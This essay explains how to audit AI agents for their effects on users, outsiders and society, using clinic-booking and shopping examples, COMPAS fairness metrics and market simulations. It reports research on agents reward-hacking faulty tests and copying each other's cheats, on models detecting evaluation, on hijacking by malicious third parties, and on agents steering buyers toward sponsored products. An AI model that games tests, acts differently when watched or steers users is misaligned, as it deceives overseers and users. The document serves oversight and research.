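# Auditing AI agents for their effects on society as well as their service to users

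## What an audit is, what an agent is, and who is affected

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and permissions to pursue a goal through a series of actions, with little supervision. It might buy groceries, apply for jobs or drive a car. An audit systematically examines an AI system or its maker against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Auditing an agent for its effects on society means examining both how well it serves its user and how its actions affect people who never chose to use it.

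An agent can serve its user well and disadvantage someone else without malfunctioning. For example, an agent might book appointments at a clinic that has too few of them. A patient tells it which specialist she needs and which days she can travel. It monitors the booking page day and night and takes a suitable slot seconds after one opens. The patient is delighted, but someone else who would have found that slot over breakfast waits another three weeks and never learns why.

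### What counts as an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as an independent, documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and judge how far it meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. Each judgement is a finding, and the auditors reach a conclusion after considering all the findings together. For the clinic agent, one criterion might be that it never books a slot the patient did not authorise. The evidence would be booking logs compared with patients' instructions, and the finding might be that the agent broke the rule in three out of two thousand bookings.

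*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) adds a condition about purpose for AI audits. An audit must examine a specific, named target and serve accountability, meaning that its result should inform a consequential judgement about the system. By this definition, a study of bias in a toy algorithm that the researchers built themselves is not an audit, however good the statistics.

Evaluation is the broadest of several related activities that are called audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. Audits include evaluations, but an evaluation can produce a number without comparing it to a standard or reporting it to anyone outside. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call a product team's examination of its own work an evaluation rather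 than an audit.

A benchmark is narrower still. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers mostly run it before release. Five hundred invented booking requests would make a decent benchmark for the clinic agent, but they wouldn't show how the agent affected the patient who lost her slot. Companies can also game a test they know in advance, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning of this.

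Monitoring is continuous observation of a system in use. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a companion to audits, because an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, the surrounding software or users' habits change. Vadlamani and colleagues go further and want auditing itself to become a kind of monitoring that continuously estimates the statistical risk that a deployed system is breaking its constraints. The distinction between monitoring and auditing is therefore partly a matter of preference, but under any definition an audit must compare what is observed with a criterion.

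An audit can lead to certification, in which an independent body attests that an organisation or system meets a standard. Many audits end without a certificate, including nearly all those by journalists and academics.

"Assurance" is also used in two senses. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow the word from accounting for an activity that covers the process of building a system as well as its outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims more at improvement than at catching faults. Brundage and colleagues use it for the degree of confidence that an audit entitles a reader to place in a claim. The second sense is more useful for comparing audits, since two reports can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence.

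### Why people began to ask for audits of AI

Much of the demand for AI audits came from a run of public failures. The best known concerns COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its scores were biased against Black defendants. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) traces the demand for audits partly to that investigation and similar incidents. *Auditing AI Book Released*, ESC Center's announcement of a 2026 book on the subject, lists other failures: false arrests after facial recognition software misidentified people with dark skin, and hiring software that preferred men.

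COMPAS was also an early example of how much an audit's result depends on the criterion. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, ProPublica found racial disparities in the rate of false positives, people whom the software rated as risky but who did not reoffend. The developer, working from the same data, answered that the scores were calibrated, so that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

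The argument about newer systems has shifted towards secrecy. Much of the information needed to settle a safety question about a leading AI model is confidential, sometimes for good reasons, and takes expertise to interpret. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publishing more will not be enough, and that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own systems. Some of the companies have agreed, at least in principle. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the importance of independent audits before new systems are released.

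An audit does not always lead to change. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted.

### Who, what, when and with what access

Anyone commissioning or reading an audit faces the same four choices, which constrain one another. The choice of auditor largely determines what access the auditor gets, as this table shows. The table combines the contractual ties that Birhane and colleagues describe with the access that Vadlamani and colleagues consider typical.

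| Auditor | Tie to the audited company | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Employees, separate from the engineers who built the system | Full, including model internals |
| Hired outsider | A contract, and often a fee from the company | Documents and some internals, under controlled terms |
| Regulator | Legal authority over the company | Some or all internals |
| Researcher, journalist or civil-society group | None | Outputs only |

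The auditors with the most access to a system also have the most reason to overlook its problems. Internal auditors can read everything, but Verma and colleagues note that the public does not regard them as independent and rarely sees their results. Researchers with no contract can publish what they like, but they have very little access to the system. Inconsistent labels add to the problem. Birhane and colleagues class a hired firm as an internal auditor because it has a contract with the company, while Kim and colleagues class the same firm as a third party because its staff sit outside the team that builds and runs the system. A reader who sees the phrase "external audit" should therefore find out who paid for it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) even proposes grading independence instead of declaring it.

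Mökander and colleagues distinguish three layers that an auditor can examine: the organisation that designs and distributes a model, the model itself before release, and the applications that people build on it. They argue that audits of all three must inform one another. In practice, most attention goes to the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which about 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and 3% the full system. The paper contrasts this with aerospace, where auditors have to test the whole system for system-level faults. It gives the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as an example of what happens without such testing. Boeing changed control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter the software's errors.

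The imbalance matters a good deal for agents. Suppose the company that runs the clinic agent sets it to hold two slots per patient, in case one falls through, and to release the spare the night before. The underlying model could pass every test and the clinic would still have empty chairs. An auditor would have to examine the application, its settings and its permissions to find the cause. Birhane and colleagues also describe a wider kind of study, the ecosystem audit, which includes the communities around a system. In one example, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families.

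The third choice is when to audit. Before deployment, auditors can test a system only on the uses they expect, though for rare and dangerous failures this is much better than waiting. After deployment, they can examine what the system actually did, but Verma and colleagues point out that a harm may spread before anyone finds and fixes it. A middle option is to release the system to a limited extent and change it as problems surface. Auditors can also return after a set interval, or after an event such as a new model or a serious incident. Effects on outsiders are a reason to audit later, because a simulated clinic can suggest how other patients will fare, but real patients can't react to the system until it is in use.

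Most of the vocabulary for describing auditors' access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a system and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set), and allows the auditor to train it further.
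- Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model: code, documents, training data, details of deployment and the developer's own test results.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum because it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access quite limited, because auditors can't try every input and so can miss unusual failures, and because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased. White-box access lets an auditor search for weaknesses far more efficiently and test whether a little further training brings back a dangerous ability.

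Model weights, however, hold no record of who missed an appointment. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators cannot make a practical assessment of broader effects on society without information about deployment. Even their broadest category of access covers only what the developer and deployer know. The waiting times of the clinic's other patients are in the clinic's files, so an auditor with full access to the AI company would still have to ask the clinic for them.

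### Agents, by degree

Being an agent is a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, bases the degree on four components: how complex the system's goals are, how complex its environment is, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can act without human intervention. The degree doesn't depend on consciousness or a human-like manner. It also differs from skill, so a superb translation program that waits for each sentence is hardly an agent.

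Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scale with two cases. A procurement agent reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps. A classifier scores an application form and passes the score to a person, who decides. For auditing purposes, they count a system as an agent if it holds credentials, uses tools and acts between human reviews. They think the classifier needs only a conventional model audit.

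That seems right about oversight but too hasty about consequences. COMPAS only produced scores for courts to consider, yet a bad score could still harm a defendant who had never used the software. Autonomy changes when a person can step in. A judge can disregard a score, but by the time a manager reviews the procurement agent's week of work, a supplier may already have gone unpaid. The auditor also has to reconstruct a sequence of actions, whereas the classifier would have left a single number.

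More parties also share responsibility. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer, which builds the model; the deployer, which turns it into a product with tools and an interface; and the user, on whose behalf the agent acts. In their example, a user asks an agent for the supplies to bake a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan, which the user discovers too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld the authority to spend. The airline, which had no part in setting up the agent, could have required a human's consent.

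### The user, the outsider and the aggregate

An audit of an agent can look for effects at three levels. The most familiar is service to the user, which here means whether the agent found the right specialist on a workable day, stayed within its permissions and kept the patient's medical details private. The second is effects on outsiders, the people who do not use the agent but are affected by its actions, such as the other patients and the clinic's staff. The third is aggregate effects, which result from many people using agents and which an auditor cannot see by examining a single use.

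A made-up example shows how much the levels can differ. Suppose a clinic releases 40 appointments a week and 100 patients want one. If nobody has an agent and appointments are allocated at random, each patient has a 40% chance. Now suppose ten patients get agents and all ten get appointments. The other 90 compete for the remaining 30, so their chance drops to 33%. That drop is a spillover, a change in an outsider's situation caused by other people's use of a system. Without agents, the ten would have had four appointments on average, so six appointments have moved to them from the other patients, and the clinic treats no more people than before.

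If 40 patients have agents, the other 60 get no appointment. If all 100 have them, everybody again has a 40% chance of getting one, but they may now be paying for an agent, and a hundred programs check the clinic's website all night. An auditor who examined any single booking at any stage would have found an agent doing its job.

An agent can also benefit outsiders. If it cancelled promptly whenever its user's plans changed, it would free slots that now go to waste. The double-booking agent would waste more slots and shrink the total below 40. Some people are more likely to lose out than others. Shavit and colleagues expect people with less digital skill or poorer access to technology to be at a disadvantage, and at a clinic some of them will be the sickest patients.

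Other aggregate effects come from agents being alike, because a shared fault can make them all fail at once. A low average error rate gives little warning of this. Shavit and colleagues describe a lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few staff to handle those cases. If every copy fails at once, the staff cannot cope and lending stops. Similarly, clinic agents built on one model could all misread a redesigned booking form on the same morning, leaving the receptionist to handle the whole queue by telephone.

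Vadlamani and colleagues call examinations at this scale large-scale impact audits, and expect them to need data over long periods and help from several disciplines. Diakopoulos repeats a caution from Birhane and colleagues that some of AI's effects on society are not suited to audits at all, and adds that some become visible only over a long time. The clinic is easier to audit because someone could count the appointments. But the count would not settle whether it was wrong to move six of them to the patients with agents. To judge that, an auditor needs a criterion of social benefit, which somebody has to choose.

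## What an audit of a deployed agent has to examine

A setting caused the double-booking clinic agent to leave chairs empty, and nothing was wrong with its model. Its tools, permissions, instructions from the deployer and memory of earlier conversations can change what it books just as easily.

### Why testing the model is not enough

An auditor has to find out what an agent can access in practice, because the settings page may not show it. In *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper that draws on interviews with AI companies and researchers, Mohanty (2026) warns that an agent may override privacy settings that a user has chosen in an app. An agent that can read everything on the screen can see a medical record even if the app hasn't given it access.

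Errors also become more likely as tasks get longer. One industry leader whom Mohanty interviewed estimates the risk by multiplying the probability of an error at each step by the number of steps. If a model that answers 99% of single questions correctly is equally accurate at each step of a 20-step booking, this rule of thumb gives a 20% chance that the booking goes wrong. The exact figure is about 18% if errors are independent.

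Memory and updates make a test hard to repeat. Suppose that in March an auditor wants to know why the agent chose a particular appointment slot back in January. Since then, the agent's memory has grown, the clinic's web page has changed, and the supplier may have updated the underlying model without telling anyone. The same request may now lead to a different booking, and the auditor can't tell which change caused it. Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French computing research institute, describes all these obstacles and recommends recording the version of every component and logging each prompt, memory access and tool call.

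Even testing a faithful copy of the whole system might not show how the agent behaves at the clinic. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them. Such a model might behave differently during a test.

### What happens when agents see each other's work

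A laboratory test usually involves one agent, but a deployed agent may work with hundreds of others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured the effect of this difference in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its visible tests, so that every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file of their teammates'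 earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a file containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw a file containing only honest work.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but the effect varied a lot between models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An auditor therefore can't test an agent alone and apply a standard correction to estimate how it will behave among other agents.

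Small differences in instructions also affected how often agents cheated. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence. An auditor who left it out when tidying up the deployer's instructions could have underestimated the cheating rate by a factor of seven.

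Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. An audit that checked only whether the system detects forbidden work would have given this team a score of over 99%. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted the cheat.

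Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheating agent in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

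Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the numbers won't transfer to a clinic. But an agent booking an appointment there could tick "urgent" on the form without cause and get a slot, and a memory that it shares with other agents could record this as a success. An audit that tested each agent with an empty memory would miss the problem. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work.

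### Questions at three levels

The table lists questions the auditor needs to ask about the clinic agent at the level of the user, outsiders and the aggregate.

| Level | Subject | Question |
|---|---|---|
| User | Task success | Did the patient get the right specialist on a day she could travel? |
| User | Loyalty | Did the agent pick the best slot for her, or one that earned somebody a fee? |
| User | Honesty | Did it tell her accurately what it had done and where it had failed? |
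| User | Authority | Did it make only the bookings she had authorised? |
| User | Security | Could a malicious web page make it hand over her medical details? |
| Outsiders | Consent | Did the clinic agree to deal with agents, and did anyone ask the other patients? |
| Outsiders | Costs shifted | Who waited longer or did extra work because of it? |
| Outsiders | Rights | Did it expose other patients' data or help anyone to discriminate against them? |
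| Outsiders | Redress | To whom can a patient who lost a slot complain, and can they put it right? |
| Aggregate | Congestion | How much traffic do all the agents together send to the booking page? |
| Aggregate | Concentration | What share of bookings passes through one company? |
| Aggregate | Sameness | Could one fault stop most of the agents at once? |
| Aggregate | Inequality | Do patients with agents wait less than equally ill patients without them? |
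| Aggregate | Jobs | What has happened to receptionists' hours and pay? |

A high task success rate can hide an agent's disloyalty to its users. If the agent steers patients to a clinic that pays its deployer, they still get appointments and may be happy with them. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare each booking with the alternatives available at the time. Mohanty lists loyalty among the unresolved issues in governing agents, and also asks whether an agent might unfairly benefit its developer by reading a competitor's commercial information.

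A failure that harms an agent's user can also harm other people. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe hijacking, in which a malicious third party instructs an agent to pass on confidential information. The attacker can use that information against the user and to find other victims, who may never have used an agent.

Redress is hard to obtain. Mohanty finds no settled way to divide liability among the companies and people behind an agent. The patient who lost her slot won't even complain, because she doesn't know that an agent took it. An auditor who works from complaints will therefore hear mostly from users. To find the harms to everyone else, someone has to compare outcomes where agents are common with outcomes where they are rare.

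The usual records are even weaker evidence of aggregate effects. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who doubt that incident reports can capture a harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody can observe it in any one case. If agents add two days to each of 3,000 patients' waits, no patient has an incident to report, but together the patients wait more than 16 extra years.

Developers' own documents rarely help. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. It looked for seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and the environment it was declining. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content better,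 but only the developers could say much about their data, costs and labour. The study left out inequality, trust and effects on employment because these depend on how people deploy a model. That was sensible for a study of models, but it means the last five rows of the table need evidence from elsewhere.

### What "serves society" could mean

Even with evidence on all fourteen subjects, an auditor would still need a set of expectations to judge the agent against. Diakopoulos notes that these expectations can come from ethical principles, standards bodies, regulations or other social norms. For an agent, "serves society" could mean at least six things.

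- Respect for listed rights: the agent breaches none of the rights on a stated list, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.
- Risk below a limit: the chance or size of a particular harm stays under a figure that somebody set in advance.
- Net benefit: the gains to everyone, added up, exceed the losses.
- Fair distribution: the gains and losses fall on people in a way that can be justified to those who do worst.
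- Improvement on what went before: people are better off than under the system that the agent replaced.
- Approval by those affected: the people who live with the results, including outsiders, accept them after learning how the agent works.

These can conflict even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose again that the clinic offers 40 appointments to 100 patients, but that late cancellations waste five of them. The clinic sees 35 patients, so each has a 35% chance of being seen. Now ten patients get agents, which cancel promptly and fill slots that other people give up. Only two appointments go to waste, so the clinic sees 38 patients, including all ten agent users. The other 90 patients share the remaining 28 appointments, and their chance falls to 31%.

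The agents pass on net benefit, because three more people see a doctor, but they fail if fair distribution means that nobody should lose out because they lack an agent. Both verdicts follow from the same figures, so more data of the same kind would not help. Knowing who the ten are might help, because if they are the sickest patients, the new distribution could be fairer than the old one. Mitchell and colleagues make the related point that treating everyone alike can disadvantage people who need more help.

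An auditor could instead compare the agents with the system they replaced, but would still have to decide whose improvement counts. The comparison also depends on an accurate account of the old system. Few clinics allocate appointments at random. If patients used to book through a telephone line that opened at eight in the morning, the old system favoured people who were free to ring at eight, and an auditor shouldn't hold the agents to a standard that the old system didn't meet.

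One difficulty in asking the people affected is deciding whom to ask. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a public forum on agents that Stanford University ran with several companies. Many participants saw value in agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks but were sceptical about using them for complex medical and financial decisions. For health and finance, there was strong support for requiring explicit consent before an agent used sensitive data. These are the concerns of people imagining themselves as users. People who expect to be waiting in a queue behind the agents might well have other priorities.

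Rights and limits are the easiest criteria for an auditor to apply because somebody has written them down, much as EU law lists the systemic risks that the largest online platforms must assess. But they may not cover what happens in the clinic example, where the agents could respect every patient's privacy, stay under every limit on errors and still move appointments from one group to another. An audit should therefore report results for users and for outsiders separately before combining them. Readers who want a total can calculate it from the separate results, which they couldn't recover from the total alone.

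### Auditing as the monitoring of constraints

Vadlamani and colleagues recommend that auditors treat the chosen criterion as a constraint and continually estimate the risk that the system is violating it, allowing for noisy and incomplete data. They call for intervention when that risk passes a set threshold.

The imaginary audit of the clinic agent, which found three unauthorised bookings in two thousand, shows why the uncertainty matters. Suppose the constraint is that such bookings stay below 0.5% of the total. The observed rate is 0.15%, and a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.4%, so the agent passes. Now suppose a second auditor checks only 200 bookings and finds no breach. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so this result doesn't establish that the agent complies.

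Both calculations assume that future bookings will resemble past ones, but an update could change the pattern overnight, so there is reason to keep checking. However, an auditor who checks every night will sooner or later see an alarming figure by chance. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods for sequential decisions, which can keep their guarantees when someone looks at the data repeatedly.

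They return to the COMPAS dispute to show how much an audit's result depends on the choice of constraint. In their example, a fairness-auditing tool applies two constraints to the same data. It finds a violation when it compares false positive rates between groups, as ProPublica did, but its results support the developer's claim when it compares false discovery rates, as the developer did.

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that ProPublica counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk and calculated the false positive rate as the share of people labelled high risk among those who were not rearrested. The false discovery rate is the share of people who were not rearrested among those labelled high risk. An invented example with two groups of 1,000 defendants shows how the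 measures can give different results.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 600 | 300 |
| Not rearrested | 400 | 700 |
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 240 | 120 |
| False discovery rate | 240 ÷ 600 = 40% | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 240 ÷ 400 = 60% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. Yet a person in group A who will not be rearrested is more than three times as likely to receive one. This follows from a general relation:

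false positive rate = hit rate × [d ÷ (1 − d)] × [p ÷ (1 − p)]

Here the hit rate is the share of rearrested people whom the software labelled high risk (60% in both groups), d is the false discovery rate, and p is the share of the group that was rearrested. If two groups have the same d but different p, their false positive rates or hit rates must also differ, however well the data are collected, unless the software never wrongly labels anyone high risk.

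*Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) reports a gap of 0.22 between the groups' false positive rates in the real COMPAS data, and a gap of 0.06 in how often a high-risk label proved correct. It allows gaps of up to 0.2, so COMPAS fails on the first measure and passes on the second. With a tolerance of 0.25 it would have passed both, so the result depends on the tolerance as well as the measure. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) searched every combination of race, sex and age group among 6,781 defendants and found that the disparity in false positives was concentrated among younger Black defendants. It also confirmed that a high-risk label was more often correct for Black defendants than for white ones.

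*Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness, but which error rate matters depends largely on who is asking. A judge using a COMPAS score wants to know how far to trust it, which the false discovery rate measures. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway, which is the false positive rate. The judge is the software's user and the defendant is an outsider, so COMPAS passed on the measure that matters to its user but failed on the one that matters to the person being scored.

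Constraint monitoring offers no way to choose between them. It also needs a measurable constraint, and Vadlamani and colleagues concede that much work on AI safety still relies on recognising unsafe behaviour when it appears. The true outcomes may also be missing. Rao and colleagues report that after deployment the correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. With COMPAS, researchers had to wait to see who was rearrested. At the clinic, a patient who gives up looking for an appointment may not appear in any record.

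### Can every social effect be audited?

Birhane and colleagues think audits can miss harms that build up gradually, such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. They argue that what people can audit depends partly on what they value and which harms they anticipate. For example, a patient who avoids a clinic because she doesn't want an AI company to handle her records won't appear in the booking logs, and an auditor who hasn't anticipated this harm won't look for it. *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further, arguing that COMPAS could pass every fairness test and still perpetuate systemic racism, because the metrics leave out the context in which courts use it.

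Some effects may be impossible to audit only because nobody kept the right records. Verma and colleagues treat auditability as dependent on a system's design and the processes around it, including whether outsiders can trace its data and decisions. A clinic, for example, could record waiting times before it allows any agents, and then allow them only on alternate weeks. An auditor would have a decent comparison within a few months. This works well for measuring waiting times but much less well for detecting patients who stayed away, although a survey of people registered with the clinic might find them.

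It also helps to divide a large effect into parts. An auditor can't measure "corporate power" all at once, but can find out what share of bookings one company handles, whether its fees have risen and how hard it would be for the clinic to leave. Audits have already examined effects on people who never chose a system. Birhane and colleagues credit journalists' investigations with helping to end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. They also see promise in ecosystem audits, which could cover people who don't appear in the logs.

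Widening an audit can make it less effective, however. Birhane and colleagues find that audits achieve more when they name a specific target and make specific demands. They cite criticism that an audit of the hiring-software company HireVue was too general to support any particular allegation or remedy. Choosing a specific target is harder with agents. If a hundred agents from a dozen companies crowd a booking page, each company can truthfully report that its own agents added little, and an audit of any one company would find almost nothing. The better target is probably the clinic's booking system, because all the agents use it and somebody there has the authority to change the rules.

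The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, worries that audits may entrench the industry's power and draw attention away from structural remedies. Better measurement would not resolve this concern, because a report that one company's agents are accurate, secure and fair could make it easier for that company to take over every clinic in the country, even if each finding were correct. Diakopoulos asks auditors to be clear about which questions they did not ask, which would at least stop the company from presenting the report as a judgement on its market share. Whether one company should control access to doctors is a political question, and Birhane and colleagues accept that such cases need moral or rights-based arguments as well as audits.

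## Shopping agents: serving the buyer and changing the market

In a single shopping experiment, researchers can measure an agent's effects on both its user, the buyer, and outsiders, including every seller whose goods the agent passes over. They can compare much of what these groups gain and lose in the same unit, money. They can also repeat one purchase thousands of times while changing a single detail, which nobody could do with a clinic's patients.

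### A shop with shuffled shelves

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), built an imitation online shop and recorded what AI agents bought there. A typical page offered eight versions of one product, such as toothpaste. Between trials the researchers shuffled the products' positions and altered their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also attached labels at random, so that differences in quality couldn't explain a label's effect. The labels were "sponsored", "overall pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning of low stock.

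To estimate each effect, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in the study of consumer choice. It gives every product a score that adds up the contributions of position, price, labels and so on. The chance of a purchase is proportional to e raised to that score. If a feature adds β to the score of a product that previously had a chance p, then:

new chance = p·e^β ÷ (1 − p + p·e^β)

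For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the "overall pick" label had a β of 1.06, which would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 24%. The table shows the results for that model and for models from OpenAI and Google, all starting from a 10% chance.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
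| "Overall pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three agents sensibly favoured products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed. But a seller with the "overall pick" label could have charged 92% more without losing sales when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper, and 138% more when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. In a real shop, the label might reflect few returns or reliable delivery. Here it was assigned at random, though the agents could not have detected this.

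The effect of position is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and position still mattered when they received the products as a plain text list. Telling them to put price first did make them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the endorsement.

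### Putting a price on loyalty

None of this shows whether the agents served their buyers. Besbes and colleagues found that agents had improved at simple tasks with one clearly best choice, but most shopping has no such choice because the right product, such as a toothpaste, depends on who will use it.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, avoid this problem by offering a model two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One description ends with an extra sentence, such as a claim that only a few are left. The researchers then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, and find the premium at which the model recommends it only half the time. They call this premium the sentence's price-equivalent.

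They ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, balancing which product carried the sentence and which was listed first. Six of the wordings they tested each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal. The price-equivalents of those six ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, a difference an auditor would have missed by testing only at equal prices. On $100 headphones, that range is $1.60 to $21.40 of the buyer's money.

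The test gives an auditor separate measures of harm to sellers and buyers. When two identical products cost the same, the buyer loses nothing if a sentence decides which one the agent picks, but the seller without the sentence loses nearly every sale. The share of choices at equal prices therefore measures the harm to that seller, while the price-equivalent measures how much the agent will overpay on the buyer's behalf.

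Even then, a premium does not always mean that the agent is disloyal to the buyer. If 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some evidence that it is good. Buecheler and colleagues therefore also test rewordings that add no information, so a buyer gains nothing by paying extra for them. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", yet the positive wording produced one of the largest premiums in the audit.

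A deployer might also earn money by steering its users. Salvi and colleagues tested this on people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where an AI assistant helped shoppers choose an eBook from a real catalogue. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the two experiments had 2,012 participants, and the sponsored books were picked at random. Substantially more people chose the sponsored books when an assistant actively promoted them than when the books had ordinary placement in search results. But when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, their choices showed no significant loss to them.

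This is only partly reassuring, because a reader might prefer the substitute to a dollar even if the assistant had talked them out of a much better book. Whatever the effect on readers, the other books lost sales to a randomly chosen competitor.

### A market with agents on both sides

The sellers in these experiments never responded. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. In its larger version, 100 agents shop for imaginary customers and 300 represent invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches, questions the restaurants' agents, receives offers and pays for one.

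Because the researchers invented the customers, they know exactly what each one wants. They calculate the benefit of a purchase as follows:

customer's gain = (value × fit) − price

Fit is 1 if the restaurant supplies every dish and amenity on the customer's list, and 0 otherwise. The value of a suitable meal to her is twice the average price of the dishes. If her order costs $12 on average, it is worth $24, so a suitable restaurant that charges $10 leaves her $14 better off. If the restaurant lacks the live music she wanted, fit is 0 and the same $10 meal leaves her $10 worse off.

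Consumer welfare, the main measure in the study, is the sum of these gains. It leaves out the restaurants' gains, but an auditor could add them from the same records. The price would cancel out because the restaurant receives what the customer pays, so the total gain, ignoring the cost of cooking, is the value of all the orders that fit. An agent that overpays therefore moves money from its customer to a restaurant, while one that picks an unsuitable restaurant wastes the whole value of the order. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) records the sellers' payoffs as well as the buyer's surplus, in an artificial market with two sellers.

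The agents served their customers fairly well when search was good. With ordinary keyword search, leading commercial models did better than picking at random among restaurants that had the right dishes, and better than picking the cheapest of them without checking amenities. When the search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

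### What honest sellers lose
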